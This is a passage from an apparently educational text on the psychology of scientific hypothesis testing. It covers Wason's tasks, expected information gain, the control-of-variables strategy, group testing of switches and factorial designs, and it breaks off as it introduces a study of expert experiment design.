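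Gorman and Gorman had better results in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984), in which people worked alone and were told to confirm, told to disconfirm, or given no strategy. Telling people to disconfirm improved their performance when they could not ask the experimenter whether a guess was right. This difference in procedure may explain the conflicting results. In Wason's version, announcing a rule is a very good test because the experimenter tells people definitively whether it is right. Without that answer, people have to find their own mistakes, as scientists do.

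Telling people to disconfirm no longer helped when the rule was even broader. In a 1987 study by Gorman, Stafford and Gorman, the three numbers only had to be different from each other. Gorman reports that people told to disconfirm did look for triples that would fail, but didn't know where to find them, and often decided that any numbers would do. That hypothesis covers every triple that fits the true rule, as well as those that don't. Every triple is therefore a positive test of it, and only one with a repeated number, such as 5-5-2, can show that it is wrong. The best kind of test had changed with the hypothesis, so a fixed instruction to run negative tests could not help.

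Asking people to find two rules helped much more. In the last of their 1980 experiments, Tweney and colleagues told participants that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED" and asked them to work out both rules. DAX triples were those in increasing order and all others were MED, so the labels gave participants the same information as yes and no. Yet 60% of participants stated the DAX rule correctly at their first announcement, compared with 21% of Wason's students. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman found an even larger difference with their broader rule, which 88% of people solved in the DAX-MED version and 21% in the ordinary one.

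The successful participants ran *fewer* negative tests than people told to disconfirm. Suppose someone thinks that DAX means increasing by two and MED means uneven steps. She tries 1-2-10 as an example of MED and learns that it is DAX. Her positive test of the MED rule was also a negative test of her DAX rule, and the result refutes both. Wason's third-year student did something similar when she proposed 1-17-23 as an example of "ascending numbers", which had replaced her earlier idea about even numbers.

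People seem to find it easier to look for examples of a second idea than to attack the only idea they have. Gorman reports a similar proposal by Farris and Revlin that many apparent attempts at disconfirmation are searches for examples of an opposite hypothesis. A person who believes the rule is "even numbers" may try 3-5-7 because she is considering "odd numbers". Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, found that a prompt to think in opposites helped. They trained people to analyse the properties of the starting triple and then identify their opposites. For 2-4-6, that would naturally lead someone to try odd, uneven or decreasing numbers.

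### Disconfirming too early

A triple takes seconds to write, and participants have only one rule to find. To study something closer to research, Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Tweney built a computer-simulated universe. In their 1978 study, participants fired particles across nine screens containing 27 objects and tried to discover the laws governing the particles' paths. Invisible boundaries around two thirds of the objects deflected the particles. Half of the participants received extensive instruction in falsification, but most participants still tried to confirm their hypotheses. According to Garavan and colleagues, the few who readily gave up a hypothesis when a result contradicted it ended further from the laws than they started.

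Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney suggested that people may need a theory, even a wrong one, before they can find any regularities. Tweney later proposed that investigators do best to seek confirmation while they know little and disconfirmation once they know more. The 1978 result supports this only weakly, because few people abandoned their hypotheses readily, and those who did may have done so because they were already confused.

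*When Falsification Fails* provides a more direct test. Twenty undergraduates majoring in science, mathematics or computer science spent two hours in a larger universe with 55 objects. Garavan and colleagues told a randomly chosen half to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove them. These students practised the method on number puzzles, and most reported following it closely. They still learned less about the universe than the students given no such advice. Their total scores on a written account of its laws, a set of predicted paths and a multiple-choice test were significantly lower (p = .04).

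One student who had received the instructions correctly suggested that something surrounded a white rectangle. His hypothesis was correct but incomplete. An invisible boundary surrounded the rectangle, but it deflected only particles that came from outside it, and grey objects had no boundary. To disprove his hypothesis, the student fired a particle through the rectangle from inside the boundary, then fired once more through the rectangle and once through a grey object, and gave up the idea. A failed prediction shows that something in the investigator's thinking is wrong, but the error may be in an assumption about where to fire from or which objects to include, so a beginner who rejects a hypothesis after every failed prediction will discard good ideas along with bad ones.

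Garavan and colleagues also think that trying to disprove ideas overloaded the students and distracted them from understanding the universe. They base these explanations on watching the students work, and the sample was very small. The instructions combined two pieces of advice, so either could have caused the harm. Half of the students had a large wall map of earlier results, meant to give them a head start, but most paid it little attention, so the study could not establish whether disconfirmation helps later on.

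Students ran between 39 and 197 experiments each, with an average of 120, and those who ran more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.44). Everyone had the same two hours, so running more experiments left less time to think about each one. Students who understood less may also have just kept running experiments. Either way, being able to run many experiments easily did not make up for poor understanding.

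### Scientists and ministers

If people learned through research to try to falsify hypotheses, practising scientists should be better at it than people without that training. Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 conservative Protestant ministers on problem-solving tasks, including Wason's. They measured how often people ran experiments meant to confirm or disconfirm their hypotheses, how long they waited before proposing a hypothesis, and how many experiments they ran for each hypothesis.

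Confirmatory experiments were common. The scientists did not reason significantly better than the ministers, who waited longer before speculating and ran more experiments per hypothesis. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) describes the ministers as relatively uneducated and adds that any differences in performance tended to favour them.

With only 45 people, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the scientists. The two groups also differed in much more than research training, so we can't attribute the ministers' patience to their lack of that training. But the result counts against the idea that a doctorate gives people a general habit of testing their beliefs severely. So does other evidence. In 1983, Kern, Mirels and Hinshaw gave 72 scientists problems in formal logic. According to Garavan and colleagues, nearly half failed to recognize that if a hypothesis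 implies a result and the result does not occur, the hypothesis is false. Scientists who fail that question on paper may still apply the principle correctly to their own experiments.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about skill in a scientist's own field. Subject knowledge doesn't help with Wason's puzzle, and assuming that a first guess has about the right breadth leads people astray. A scientist who knows her subject well enough that her guesses usually do have about the right breadth can form a hypothesis early and run a few positive tests with much less risk. Outside her field, she may work just as quickly without the knowledge that made it safe to do so. The scientists ran fewer experiments per hypothesis than the ministers did and gained nothing by it.

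## Choosing the most informative experiment among rival hypotheses

An investigator who is considering several rival hypotheses can look for an experiment that would distinguish them. If every hypothesis predicts a different result and the result is reliable, one run is enough. Usually the predictions differ only in part and some hypotheses are more likely than others, so she needs a way to compare imperfect experiments. In the 1950s, statisticians developed *optimal experiment design*, a method for calculating in advance how useful an experiment's result is likely to be.

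Psychologists later adopted the method as a theory of how people choose tests and questions. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018) reviews its successes and gaps. The calculation needs a list of hypotheses with their probabilities, a list of possible experiments, the chance of each result under each hypothesis, and a measure of how valuable a result is.

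### Entropy and expected information gain

The most common measure starts from *entropy*, which is the investigator's uncertainty in bits:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*h*) log₂ *P*(*h*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *P*(*h*) is the probability she gives it, and Σ means adding up the terms for all the hypotheses. Log₂ *x* is the power to which 2 must be raised to get *x*, so log₂ of ¼ is −2. Four equally likely hypotheses contribute ¼ × 2 = 0.5 bits each, which makes 2 bits in total. If she is certain of one hypothesis, the entropy is zero.

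The expected information gain of an experiment *e* is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

*EIG*(*e*) = *H* − Σ *P*(*r*) *H*(*r*)

In this formula, *r* is a possible result, *P*(*r*) is its probability, and *H*(*r*) is the entropy that would remain after she saw it. To find *H*(*r*), she uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of *r* if that hypothesis is true, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

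For example, suppose an investigator considers four rules for BigTrak's "repeat N" key: the tank repeats the last N steps once (the correct rule), the whole program once, the whole program N times, or the last step N times. The table lists the predictions in that order, with letters standing for different steps. It then gives the expected information gain, first for an investigator who considers the rules equally likely and then for one who strongly favours the last two, in which N is the number of repetitions.

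| Experiment | Predictions of the four rules | Rules equally likely | Counting rules favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repeat 1 | A / A / A / A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| ABC, repeat 1 | C / ABC / ABC / C | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| ABC, repeat 3 | ABC / ABC / ABC three times / CCC | 1.5 bits | 1.37 bits |
| ABC, repeat 2 | BC / ABC / ABC twice / CC | 2 bits | 1.47 bits |

If the four rules are equally likely, the starting entropy is 2 bits. Half the time, "ABC, repeat 3" identifies the rule, and half the time it leaves two rules, or 1 bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.5 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.5 bits.

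Most undergraduates in the BigTrak study began with a counting rule, so equal probabilities describe them poorly. In the last column, each counting rule has a probability of 0.45 and each of the others has 0.05. The starting entropy falls to 1.47 bits because the investigator feels surer of the answer. "Repeat 2" is still the best choice, but its lead over "repeat 3" shrinks from 0.5 bits to 0.1. The two experiments differ only in whether they can separate the first two rules, and she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that either is true. An investigator who is confident in the wrong rule can therefore calculate correctly and still see little reason to prefer the experiment that would help most.

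### Rival measures

Reducing entropy is one goal among several. *Probability gain* is the increase in the investigator's chance of naming the right hypothesis if she has to guess. *Impact* is the total amount by which her probabilities move, up or down. Both rank the four robot experiments in the same order as information gain, but in other problems the measures conflict. In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) used a computer to find such problems.

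In one of them, 70% of plankton specimens belong to species A and 30% to species B. A student classifying a specimen may look at one feature, the eye or the claw. One form of the eye occurs in 24% of species B and never in A, and one form of the claw occurs in 57% of species A and never in B. The researchers varied which body part played which role.

Of 1,000 specimens, 700 are species A and 300 are species B, so the student would get 700 right by guessing A every time. The eye identifies 72 specimens as B for certain. The other 928 are mostly A, so she guesses A for those and gets 772 right in all. The claw identifies 399 specimens as A for certain and leaves 301 of species A and 300 of species B. Her best guess for those is still A, so the claw never changes her answer and she still gets 700 right. Yet the claw provides 0.28 bits of information on average and the eye only 0.13, and the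 claw also scores higher on impact.

Nelson and colleagues trained 129 students to classify simulated plankton, with feedback after every guess. The 113 who learned the probabilities typically needed about 700 to 1,100 trials, depending on the condition. They then classified another 101 specimens, choosing one feature to look at each time. In the problem above, 82% of them mostly chose the feature with the higher probability gain, and the median student chose it 97% of the time. The results in three other problems were at least as clear.

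The preference disappeared when people read the same probabilities as percentages, and only 27% picked the feature with the higher probability gain. Students who had just spent over an hour learning about the plankton did no better on an equivalent problem about aliens, and their choices in one task did not predict their choices in the other. People seem to handle statistics quite differently when they have learned them from experience rather than read them.

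The plankton study is weaker evidence about what people want from experiments in general. The training rewarded correct guesses and displayed a running percentage of them, which is what probability gain measures, so the students may have learned to seek whatever the task rewarded. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether scientists testing hypotheses do the same.

The best choice can reverse again when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose species B is toxic, so that mistaking a B for an A does two units of harm and the opposite mistake does one. Guessing A every time does 600 units of harm per 1,000 specimens. Looking at the eye first lowers that to 456, while looking at the claw lowers it to 301, because the student can now call all the doubtful specimens B. Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, call this measure expected utility gain, and it can also include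 the time or money the test takes. A doctor may reasonably prefer a quick test to a more informative one that takes days. However, Coenen and colleagues cite studies in which participants chose information as if all mistakes were equally bad, and suggest that this may be sensible for people who expect to reuse what they learn.

### The card puzzle as a choice of experiment

Information gain became prominent in psychology through Wason's card puzzle, in which people test the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that 4% of participants chose only the E and the 7, the two cards that logic requires, while 46% chose the E and the 4.

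Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argue that these choices are reasonable if people are trying to learn whether the rule always holds or the letters and numbers are unrelated. They also assume that vowels and even numbers are rare.

A hypothetical deck of 100 such cards, in which 10 have vowels and 20 have even numbers, illustrates why rarity matters. The two descriptions are equally likely at the start.

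| Card turned over | What to look for | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if there is no connection | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Even number | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| 4 | Vowel | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| 7 | Vowel | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| K | Even number | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

In Wason's selection task, people choose which of four cards (E, K, 4 and 7) to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. A vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule, but it would turn up only one time in ten even if the rule were false. Turning over the 4 can't refute the rule, but on average it shifts the odds that the rule is true more than turning over the 7 does. Ranked by this average shift, the cards run E, 4, 7, K, which is also the order in which people tend to choose them.

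This defence depends on treating the four cards as a sample from a larger deck. If the claim is only about the four cards on the table, nothing on the back of the 4 can affect whether it is true, so turning that card has zero information gain. According to Oaksford and Chater's reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Donald Laming called their assumptions unjustifiable and held that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic.

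Researchers have tested the rarity assumption separately. Coenen and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues told participants that both features were common. Participants then tried to falsify the rule more often, as the theory predicts. This is better support than the model's fit to Wason's original results, because those results were known before the model existed. It doesn't show that people calculate information in bits, and Oaksford and Chater did not claim that they do. They allowed that people might choose well because of learning or innate tendencies.

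### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, a player identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. If all the objects are equally likely, the best next question divides the remaining ones as evenly as possible. With 12 cartoon monsters, a question that picks out three of them yields 0.81 bits of information, one that picks out two yields 0.65, and "Is it this one?" yields 0.41. A player who aims for an even split therefore always chooses the question with the highest information gain, without having to calculate it.

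Children gradually learn to choose informative questions. Mosher and Hornsby found in 1966 that six-year-olds tended to ask about one object at a time, while eleven-year-olds and adults asked about features that several objects shared. But Ruggeri, Lombrozo, Griffiths and Xu reported in 2015 that younger children looked inefficient largely because they kept asking questions after they had enough information to know the answer.

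Five-year-olds can identify the more informative of two questions. In *Why is Toma late to school again?*, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu gave them storybooks about a boy who was late on several days for various reasons. The researchers varied how often each reason occurred, and asked the children which question would be better for finding out why he was late again.

Preschoolers also seem to notice when there is something to learn. In a 2011 study by Cook, Goodman and Schulz, some children saw that every bead made a machine play music, while others saw that only some beads did. Each child then received two beads joined together. Children who had seen some beads fail pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately. Those who had seen every bead work, and so had no reason to doubt either one, rarely did this.

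Adults show the same gap between recognizing a good question and thinking of one. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2016) showed people partly uncovered boards from a game like Battleship and let them ask any question with a one-word answer, such as how long the yellow ship was. Few people came close to the most informative question. When other participants chose from a list of these questions, they preferred the most informative ones, much as the theory predicts. A scientist reviewing a colleague's plans may therefore be good at judging experiments she would never have thought of herself. Laboratory meetings could help, because once one person suggests a good experiment, the others can recognize it.

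### Intervening on causal systems

In 2003, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and two colleagues used a task closer to real experimentation than twenty questions, because participants could change something and see what happened. The task involved a story about aliens who could read each other's minds. Participants first watched the aliens' thoughts and guessed who was reading whom. They then placed a thought in one alien's head and watched where it spread.

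A model that considered only a short list of connection patterns predicted people's choices of test well, while one that weighed every possible pattern predicted them badly. The short list contained each person's favourite pattern, simpler versions of it with some connections missing, and a pattern with no connections. People chose tests that were informative about the few explanations they had in mind. However, the researchers tried several short lists, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

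Repeated interventions also place demands on memory. Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015) studied sequences of interventions and described their participants as "conservative forgetful scholars". Coenen and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that learners often hold a single hypothesis and adapt it as results come in, rather than tracking many.

How close people come to the optimum also depends on the circumstances. In experiments by Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015), participants had to decide which of two causal diagrams described a three-part system. They could switch parts on or off and watch the others. Their choices mixed maximizing information with positive testing, which here meant activating a part that should affect the others. Participants moved towards maximizing information if they had first practised on problems where positive tests usually revealed nothing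 and wasted their money. Others, who had only seconds to decide, relied more on positive tests. A research career could provide similar practice, but these experiments did not compare scientists with anyone else.

### Objections and replies

Coenen and colleagues object first that the calculation requires a list of hypotheses but doesn't help in making one. Suppose that someone thinks only of counting rules, as the unsuccessful children did with the repeat key, and considers the two listed above equally likely. Each three-step experiment in the table then yields exactly 1 bit, so she has no reason to choose "repeat 2", the only one that would reveal the correct rule. She could reserve some probability for "something else", but "something else" predicts nothing, so she can't put it into the formula.

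One reply is that people build short lists from memory and then choose well among the items. A computer model called HyGene builds such lists by retrieving explanations that accounted for similar observations in the past. Coenen and colleagues add that some good questions need no hypotheses. A person who knows that raccoons are mammals and that mammals sleep can ask where raccoons sleep without an answer in mind. In both replies, the quality of an experiment depends on prior knowledge. If they are right, a domain expert could gain more bits per experiment than a novice who is equally good at calculating, because the expert's list more often includes the true explanation.

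Another objection is that the best next experiment may be a poor way to begin a series. Suppose a machine has one of four faults. Two are common (probability 5/12 each) and two are rare (1/12 each). Test X distinguishes the two common faults but gives a random result if the fault is rare. Test Y shows whether the fault is common or rare. Test Z distinguishes the two rare faults.

Test X yields 0.83 bits of information and test Y only 0.65, so an engineer who looks one step ahead starts with X. She then needs Y to check whether she can trust X's result, and one time in six she also needs Z, which makes 2.17 tests on average. If she starts with Y, she always finishes in two tests, because she then knows whether to use X or Z next.

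Meier and Blair gave people a classification problem of this kind in 2013. Participants learned to start with the more efficient question, but often only after dozens or hundreds of trials. Meder and colleagues also describe a 2019 game with monsters in which questions about colour and shape were equally informative at first, but asking about colour first left better questions for later. Children and adults almost entirely ignored this difference.

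Researchers can calculate the best sequence of experiments for small problems, but no practical method exists for large ones in general. Looking only one step ahead is often a reasonable compromise. In the machine example, it takes only a sixth of a test more on average than the best sequence. The disadvantage could be far greater in a laboratory where the first experiment determines which equipment the scientists buy.

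Even looking one step ahead can take too much calculation. Three variables can form 25 different causal diagrams, and five can form 29,281. Nobody compares thousands of diagrams mentally before choosing an experiment. Defenders of the theory usually answer that it describes which experiments people choose, not how they choose them. Simple methods can produce nearly the same choices. In the game of twenty questions, a player can ask questions that split the remaining possibilities in half. With two causal diagrams, a person can find an arrow that differs between them and test that connection.

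If the theory makes no claim about what happens in people's heads, researchers can adjust the assumed hypotheses, probabilities or goals until almost any choice looks optimal. Coenen and colleagues ask researchers to test these assumptions separately, as Oaksford and his colleagues did with the assumption of rarity.

Scientists can use a computer to calculate which experiment would best distinguish rival hypotheses, as psychologists have done when studying how people choose informative tests. *Finding useful questions* (2005), by Jonathan Nelson, showed that earlier experiments on categories, medical diagnosis and the card puzzle could not distinguish between several of the main measures of a question's value, and so could not show which of them people use. Most of those experiments had other aims, so they are not a fair test of the researchers' skill at choosing experiments. A computer search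 found the plankton problems that did separate the measures, and Nelson and colleagues remark that the disagreements it found between them were often not obvious. The search was possible only because psychologists had already written the rival theories as formulas.

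## Isolating a cause: when to vary one thing at a time

A well-chosen test can still fail to isolate a cause if something else changes along with the factor being tested. The usual safeguard is the *control-of-variables strategy*, changing one factor between two trials while holding the others fixed. Schools teach it as the basis of a fair experiment, and developmental psychologists have long used it to measure how well children reason. The strategy works well for many problems but takes more experiments than necessary for others.

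### Two balls and two ramps

In *All Other Things Being Equal*, Chen and Klahr (1999) gave children two wooden ramps. Each ramp could be steep or shallow, rough or smooth, and have a long or short run. The children rolled a golf ball or a rubber ball down each ramp and saw how far the ball travelled up some steps on the other side.

Suppose a child wants to know whether the steepness of a ramp affects how far a ball rolls. She rolls a golf ball down a steep, smooth, short ramp and a rubber ball down a shallow, rough, long one, and the golf ball goes further. This is a *confounded experiment*, in which two or more factors change together, so she cannot tell which of them caused the result. She can conclude only that at least one of the four differences matters. If the balls had travelled equally far, she could not have concluded that steepness has no effect, because the longer run might have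 made up for the shallower slope.

For a controlled comparison, she rolls golf balls down two smooth, short ramps, one steep and one shallow. If the ball on the steep ramp goes clearly further, steepness made the difference. Strictly, she has learned this only for golf balls on smooth, short ramps, and has learned nothing about the other three factors.

### Learning by practice

In 1958, Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget claimed that children cannot isolate variables until adolescence, when they begin to reason abstractly, and that teaching cannot speed this up. *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy* (Schwichow, Croker and colleagues, 2016) reports that early tests of the claim about teaching had mixed results. In a 1973 study by Case and Fry, trained six-year-olds did better than untrained ones, but a 1984 study found that training made no difference to 14-year-olds.

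Without teaching, progress is slow. In a 1995 study of how people's strategies change, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn and three colleagues had adults and fourth graders, who are about nine or ten, investigate problems with several variables over 20 sessions in 10 weeks. According to Chen and Klahr, even after that practice, fewer than 75% of the adults' inferences and fewer than 25% of the children's were valid.

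Kuhn (2007), in *Reasoning About Multiple Variables*, had better results with 30 fourth graders. They used a program with five features, such as soil type and snake activity, three of which affected the risk of an earthquake. At first, no child made a controlled comparison and drew the right conclusion from it. The children then worked, mostly in pairs, on a similar problem about ancient ships for about seven sessions over nine weeks. Most made substantial progress, although nobody taught them the strategy.

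The children still had trouble using what they had found. When Kuhn asked them to predict how new combinations of features would affect a voyage, they tended to leave out some of the causes they had already identified, and they named different causes from one prediction to the next. A child can apparently learn to isolate causes without learning to combine them.

Some experiments may be confounded because the experimenter is trying to learn everything at once. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?* (2005), Kuhn and Dean suggested to low-performing sixth graders that they investigate a single factor. The students began to control the other factors more often, although the researchers had not mentioned them.

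### Instruction or discovery

Chen and Klahr tested teaching directly by randomly assigning 87 children aged about 7 to 10 to three groups. One group received an explanation of the strategy, with good and bad examples, and answered questions about why they had set up each test and whether they could "tell for sure" from its result. A second group answered the questions without any explanation, and a third just ran experiments.

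Before any teaching, second graders controlled 26% of their comparisons, third graders 34% and fourth graders 48%. Children who chose at random, but made sure the factor under test differed, would have controlled about 8%. In the group that received the explanation, the share rose from 34% to 65%. It was still above 60% a week later, when the children moved to new materials, such as from springs to ramps or sinking objects. The other two groups did not improve significantly.

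The training also helped children learn about the materials, though Chen and Klahr measured this at only one of their two schools. Even after first using the strategy correctly and explaining it, trained children failed to do so again on 24% of later trials, compared with 68% for children who had only answered questions.

Seven months later, children at the other school judged experiments on paper about topics such as plants, cookies and drink sales. By then, all the original study's participants there had received training. Of the trained children who had been fourth graders during the study, 79% judged at least 13 of 15 experiments correctly, compared with 15% of classmates who had not taken part. The difference among the younger children was not significant. This evidence is weaker than the first result because the trained children had volunteered for the study and their classmates had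 not, and there were only 24 trained children in all.

*The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (Klahr and Nigam, 2004) compared instruction with discovery in 112 third and fourth graders. Both groups designed experiments with the ramps, but only one received examples and explanations. Excluding eight children who already knew to vary one thing at a time, 77% of the instructed children then changed only one variable in at least three of four experiments, compared with 23% of the discovery group.

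Supporters of discovery learning argue that children can apply what they work out for themselves more widely than what they are taught. A week later, Klahr and Nigam asked the children to criticize two flawed science-fair posters, one on whether holes affect the flight of a ping-pong ball and one on whether boys or girls have better memories. The children who had mastered the strategy through instruction did as well as the 12 who had discovered it, but 12 is too few to rule out a moderate advantage for discovery.

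The discovery group also had an unusually hard task. These children got no feedback or guiding questions and had only one session to learn, while Kuhn's fourth graders had weeks. Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, followed children for longer and concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting mastery. The two sides were partly measuring different things. A short lesson is a much quicker way to get children to design a controlled experiment, but many will need practice to keep doing it.

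Schwichow and colleagues combined 72 studies of teaching students to vary one thing at a time and found an average benefit of 0.61 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student above about 73% of an untaught group. Results were better when teachers demonstrated good experiments or created a conflict in students' minds, for instance by getting them to notice that their own experiment could not support their conclusion. No other feature of the teaching that the researchers examined reliably made a difference. Results also varied a great deal with the kind of test, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

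### Wanting a good result

People sometimes change several things at once because they want a good outcome more than they want to know its cause. A child who thinks her job is to make the ball go as far as possible will sensibly choose a steep, smooth, long ramp. If she compares it with a shallow, rough, short one, she gets a large difference but can't tell which change caused it. She has worked like an engineer trying to produce an effect, when the researcher wanted her to look for its cause, as a scientist would. Schwichow and colleagues list this among the common misunderstandings that other researchers have identified. Another is taking the idea of a fair test too far and making both ramps identical.

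In 1980, the psychologist J. E. Tschirgi showed that the outcome can change which test people choose. In one of her stories, a character bakes a cake with margarine, honey and wholewheat flour, and thinks the honey explains how it turned out. Children and adults had to choose how he could prove it. They mostly chose a controlled test when the cake was bad, replacing the honey and keeping everything else the same. When it was good, they mostly kept the honey and changed the other ingredients.

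Keeping the honey is a reasonable way to get another good cake if the honey was responsible, but a poor way to find out whether it was. A second good cake would show that the margarine and wholewheat flour were not essential, but a cake with sugar instead of honey might have been just as good. The adults made the same choices as the children, so these choices are not simply a sign of immature reasoning. Someone who has to eat the cake has a reason to protect a good outcome, as does an engineer with a working machine or a doctor whose patient is recovering.

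### Eight switches

The control-of-variables strategy can be inefficient even when finding the cause is the only goal. Suppose eight switches might control a light, exactly one of them works, and each is equally likely to be that one. An investigator who tries them singly may find it on any of the first seven tests. If the seventh also fails, she knows that it must be the eighth. The average number of tests is therefore

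(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375.

If an experimenter turns on four of eight switches together, she learns which half contains the working one. She then turns on two of the remaining four, and finally one of the remaining two. This always takes three tests. The advantage over testing one switch at a time grows with the number of switches. With 20 switches, testing one at a time takes an average of 10.45 tests, while halving takes 4.4.

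Her first test changed four switches at once, so a teacher applying the usual rule of varying one thing at a time would call it confounded. The confounding does no harm, because she concludes only whether the working switch is among the four, and then runs more tests to separate them. Ben, the baker who fixed two suspected faults in his first loaf, did the same.

Halving works because causes are rare. The table compares the expected information gain from her first test under three beliefs about the switches, assuming any working switch is enough to turn on the light.

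| Belief about the eight switches | Turn on one | Turn on four |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one works | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| Each has an even chance of working | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |
| Exactly seven work | 0.54 bits | 0 bits |

If seven switches work, any group of two or more will turn on the light, so she learns nothing from testing a group. If each switch has an even chance of working, a group of four will turn on the light 15 times out of 16, so she learns little from testing one. Testing one switch at a time is better in both cases.

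Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Testing one or multiple*, tested whether people adjust their experiments to how rare causes are. They gave 30 adults a box with six switches and a wheel. Each participant had six tokens worth 50 cents, paid one for every test, and kept the rest if they gave the right answer. The researchers told half of them that only one switch worked and the other half that only one was broken. When one switch was broken, 14 of 15 people tested the switches one at a time. When one switch worked, only 4 of 15 did, and everyone who consistently tested several at once split the remaining candidates in half.

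In a second experiment, with 131 people online, the number of switches ranged from four to 20. When only one switch worked, people were more likely to test switches in groups as the number of switches increased. With four or six switches, testing one at a time was at least as common as testing groups.

Some people kept testing one switch at a time after practice. In another experiment, 37 people worked through five boards of six switches, knowing each time that only one switch worked. Of the 14 who began the first board by testing a single switch, only one had changed to halving by the fifth. Halving six switches saves only two thirds of a test on average, so they had little reason to change. But people who tested groups also narrowed the possibilities to the right switch more often, 95% of the time compared with 78% for those who tested single switches.

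Coenen and colleagues suggest that testing one variable at a time is easier to remember and interpret, and that school science may have made it a habit. If school is responsible, lessons like those in the ramp studies could make students slower at solving problems with many possible causes but few actual ones. This is speculation, because the researchers did not compare people with different schooling.

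Some participants also paid for tests they didn't need. In the online experiment, six of the seven people who had identified the working switch only by elimination tested again, compared with six of the 48 who had already seen it turn on the light. Testing again wastes money if the board is perfectly reliable, but it would often be wise in a laboratory. There, one misread result during halving sends the investigator to the wrong half, and she may not notice until she tests the supposed cause by itself.

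### When causes depend on each other

In this puzzle, a switch that works does so however the other switches are set, but the effect of a real cause often depends on other causes. Suppose a baker tries two rising times and two kitchen temperatures and gets loaves of these heights.

| | Cool kitchen | Warm kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Short rise | 6 cm | 10 cm |
| Long rise | 10 cm | 5 cm |

She usually bakes in a cool kitchen with a short rise. If she changes one thing at a time in properly controlled experiments, she finds that a longer rise adds 4 cm and a warmer kitchen also adds 4 cm. She might then expect 14 cm from making both changes, but she would get her worst loaf, because dough that rises too long in a warm room collapses. This is an *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. A longer rise adds 4 cm in a cool kitchen but takes away 5 cm in a warm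 one.

A *factorial design* reveals interactions by including every combination of the chosen settings. The statistician Ronald Fisher promoted such designs for farm experiments in the 1920s, and they are now routine in fields such as experimental psychology. The baker can still make controlled comparisons in the table, such as between the two cool loaves or the two loaves with short rises, and she can repeat each comparison at more than one setting of the other factor.

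Factorial designs can also save work when results vary by chance. Suppose the baker wants to compare four loaves with four others for each of three factors. If she changes one factor at a time, she needs four ordinary loaves and four more for each change, or 16 in all. Three factors with two settings each make eight combinations. If she bakes each combination once, she has four loaves at each setting of every factor, so eight loaves provide all three comparisons. She should also look at the combinations, not just the averages. In the table above, a longer rise has a large effect at each temperature but changes the average height by only half a centimetre.

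The number of combinations doubles with every added two-level factor, so eight factors make 256. Experimenters often run only a carefully chosen fraction of them, but then they can't separate some interactions from other effects.

Halving can fail when causes interact. Suppose the light needs two particular switches on together. If the investigator turns on four of the eight at random, she has a four in seven chance of splitting the pair. The light then stays off, she wrongly concludes that the other four contain the cause, and no later test within those four will turn it on. Testing the switches one at a time would also fail.

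### Choosing between the designs

The baker's choice depends first on whether she needs a good loaf or wants to know why the last one failed. If guests are coming tonight, she should replace every ingredient she suspects. If the new loaf rises, she can look for the cause later by putting the old ingredients back.

If a baker wants to find the cause, she should first estimate how many of the possible factors matter. If the list is long and probably only one matters, she should test factors in groups, as long as one change can't cancel another. Two changes with opposite effects can leave a loaf looking the same, and she would then dismiss both. If she expects most factors to matter, or has no idea how many do, she should start by changing one at a time. When Coenen and colleagues didn't tell people how many switches worked, 58% began by testing one switch and 10% began by testing half of them.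 Testing one switch was also the most informative choice for someone with no idea how many worked.

An experimenter should use a factorial design when she has reason to suspect an interaction, or when she will eventually use the changes together. This design is usually practical for only a few factors, so she may first need to eliminate most of the others in groups.

Testing each suspect separately can be the better choice when time matters. Halving eight suspects takes three rounds, which must run one after another because each test depends on the previous result. If a round takes a day and extra loaves cost little, she can bake all eight test loaves at once, as Anna did with her four, and finish two days earlier.

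## Designing a study in a professional field: subject knowledge and general skill

The baker already knows what a good loaf is and which ingredients she can change, but professional researchers often start with only a vague question. They have to decide what to measure, whom to study, and whether an experiment is the right way to answer the question. Several studies have examined how much these decisions depend on knowledge of the subject and how much on a general skill that applies across fields.

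### A taste test for a cola maker

Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, gave 19 people a deliberately vague problem. In it, the maker of Coca-Cola has received complaints that the drink no longer tastes as good, and wants a study of exactly what people taste when they drink it, with Pepsi and a house brand for comparison. Four participants were domain experts, with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments on the senses. Three were task experts, with as much experience of designing experiments in other areas. The rest were three graduate students and nine undergraduates. All 19 planned the study aloud but did not run it.

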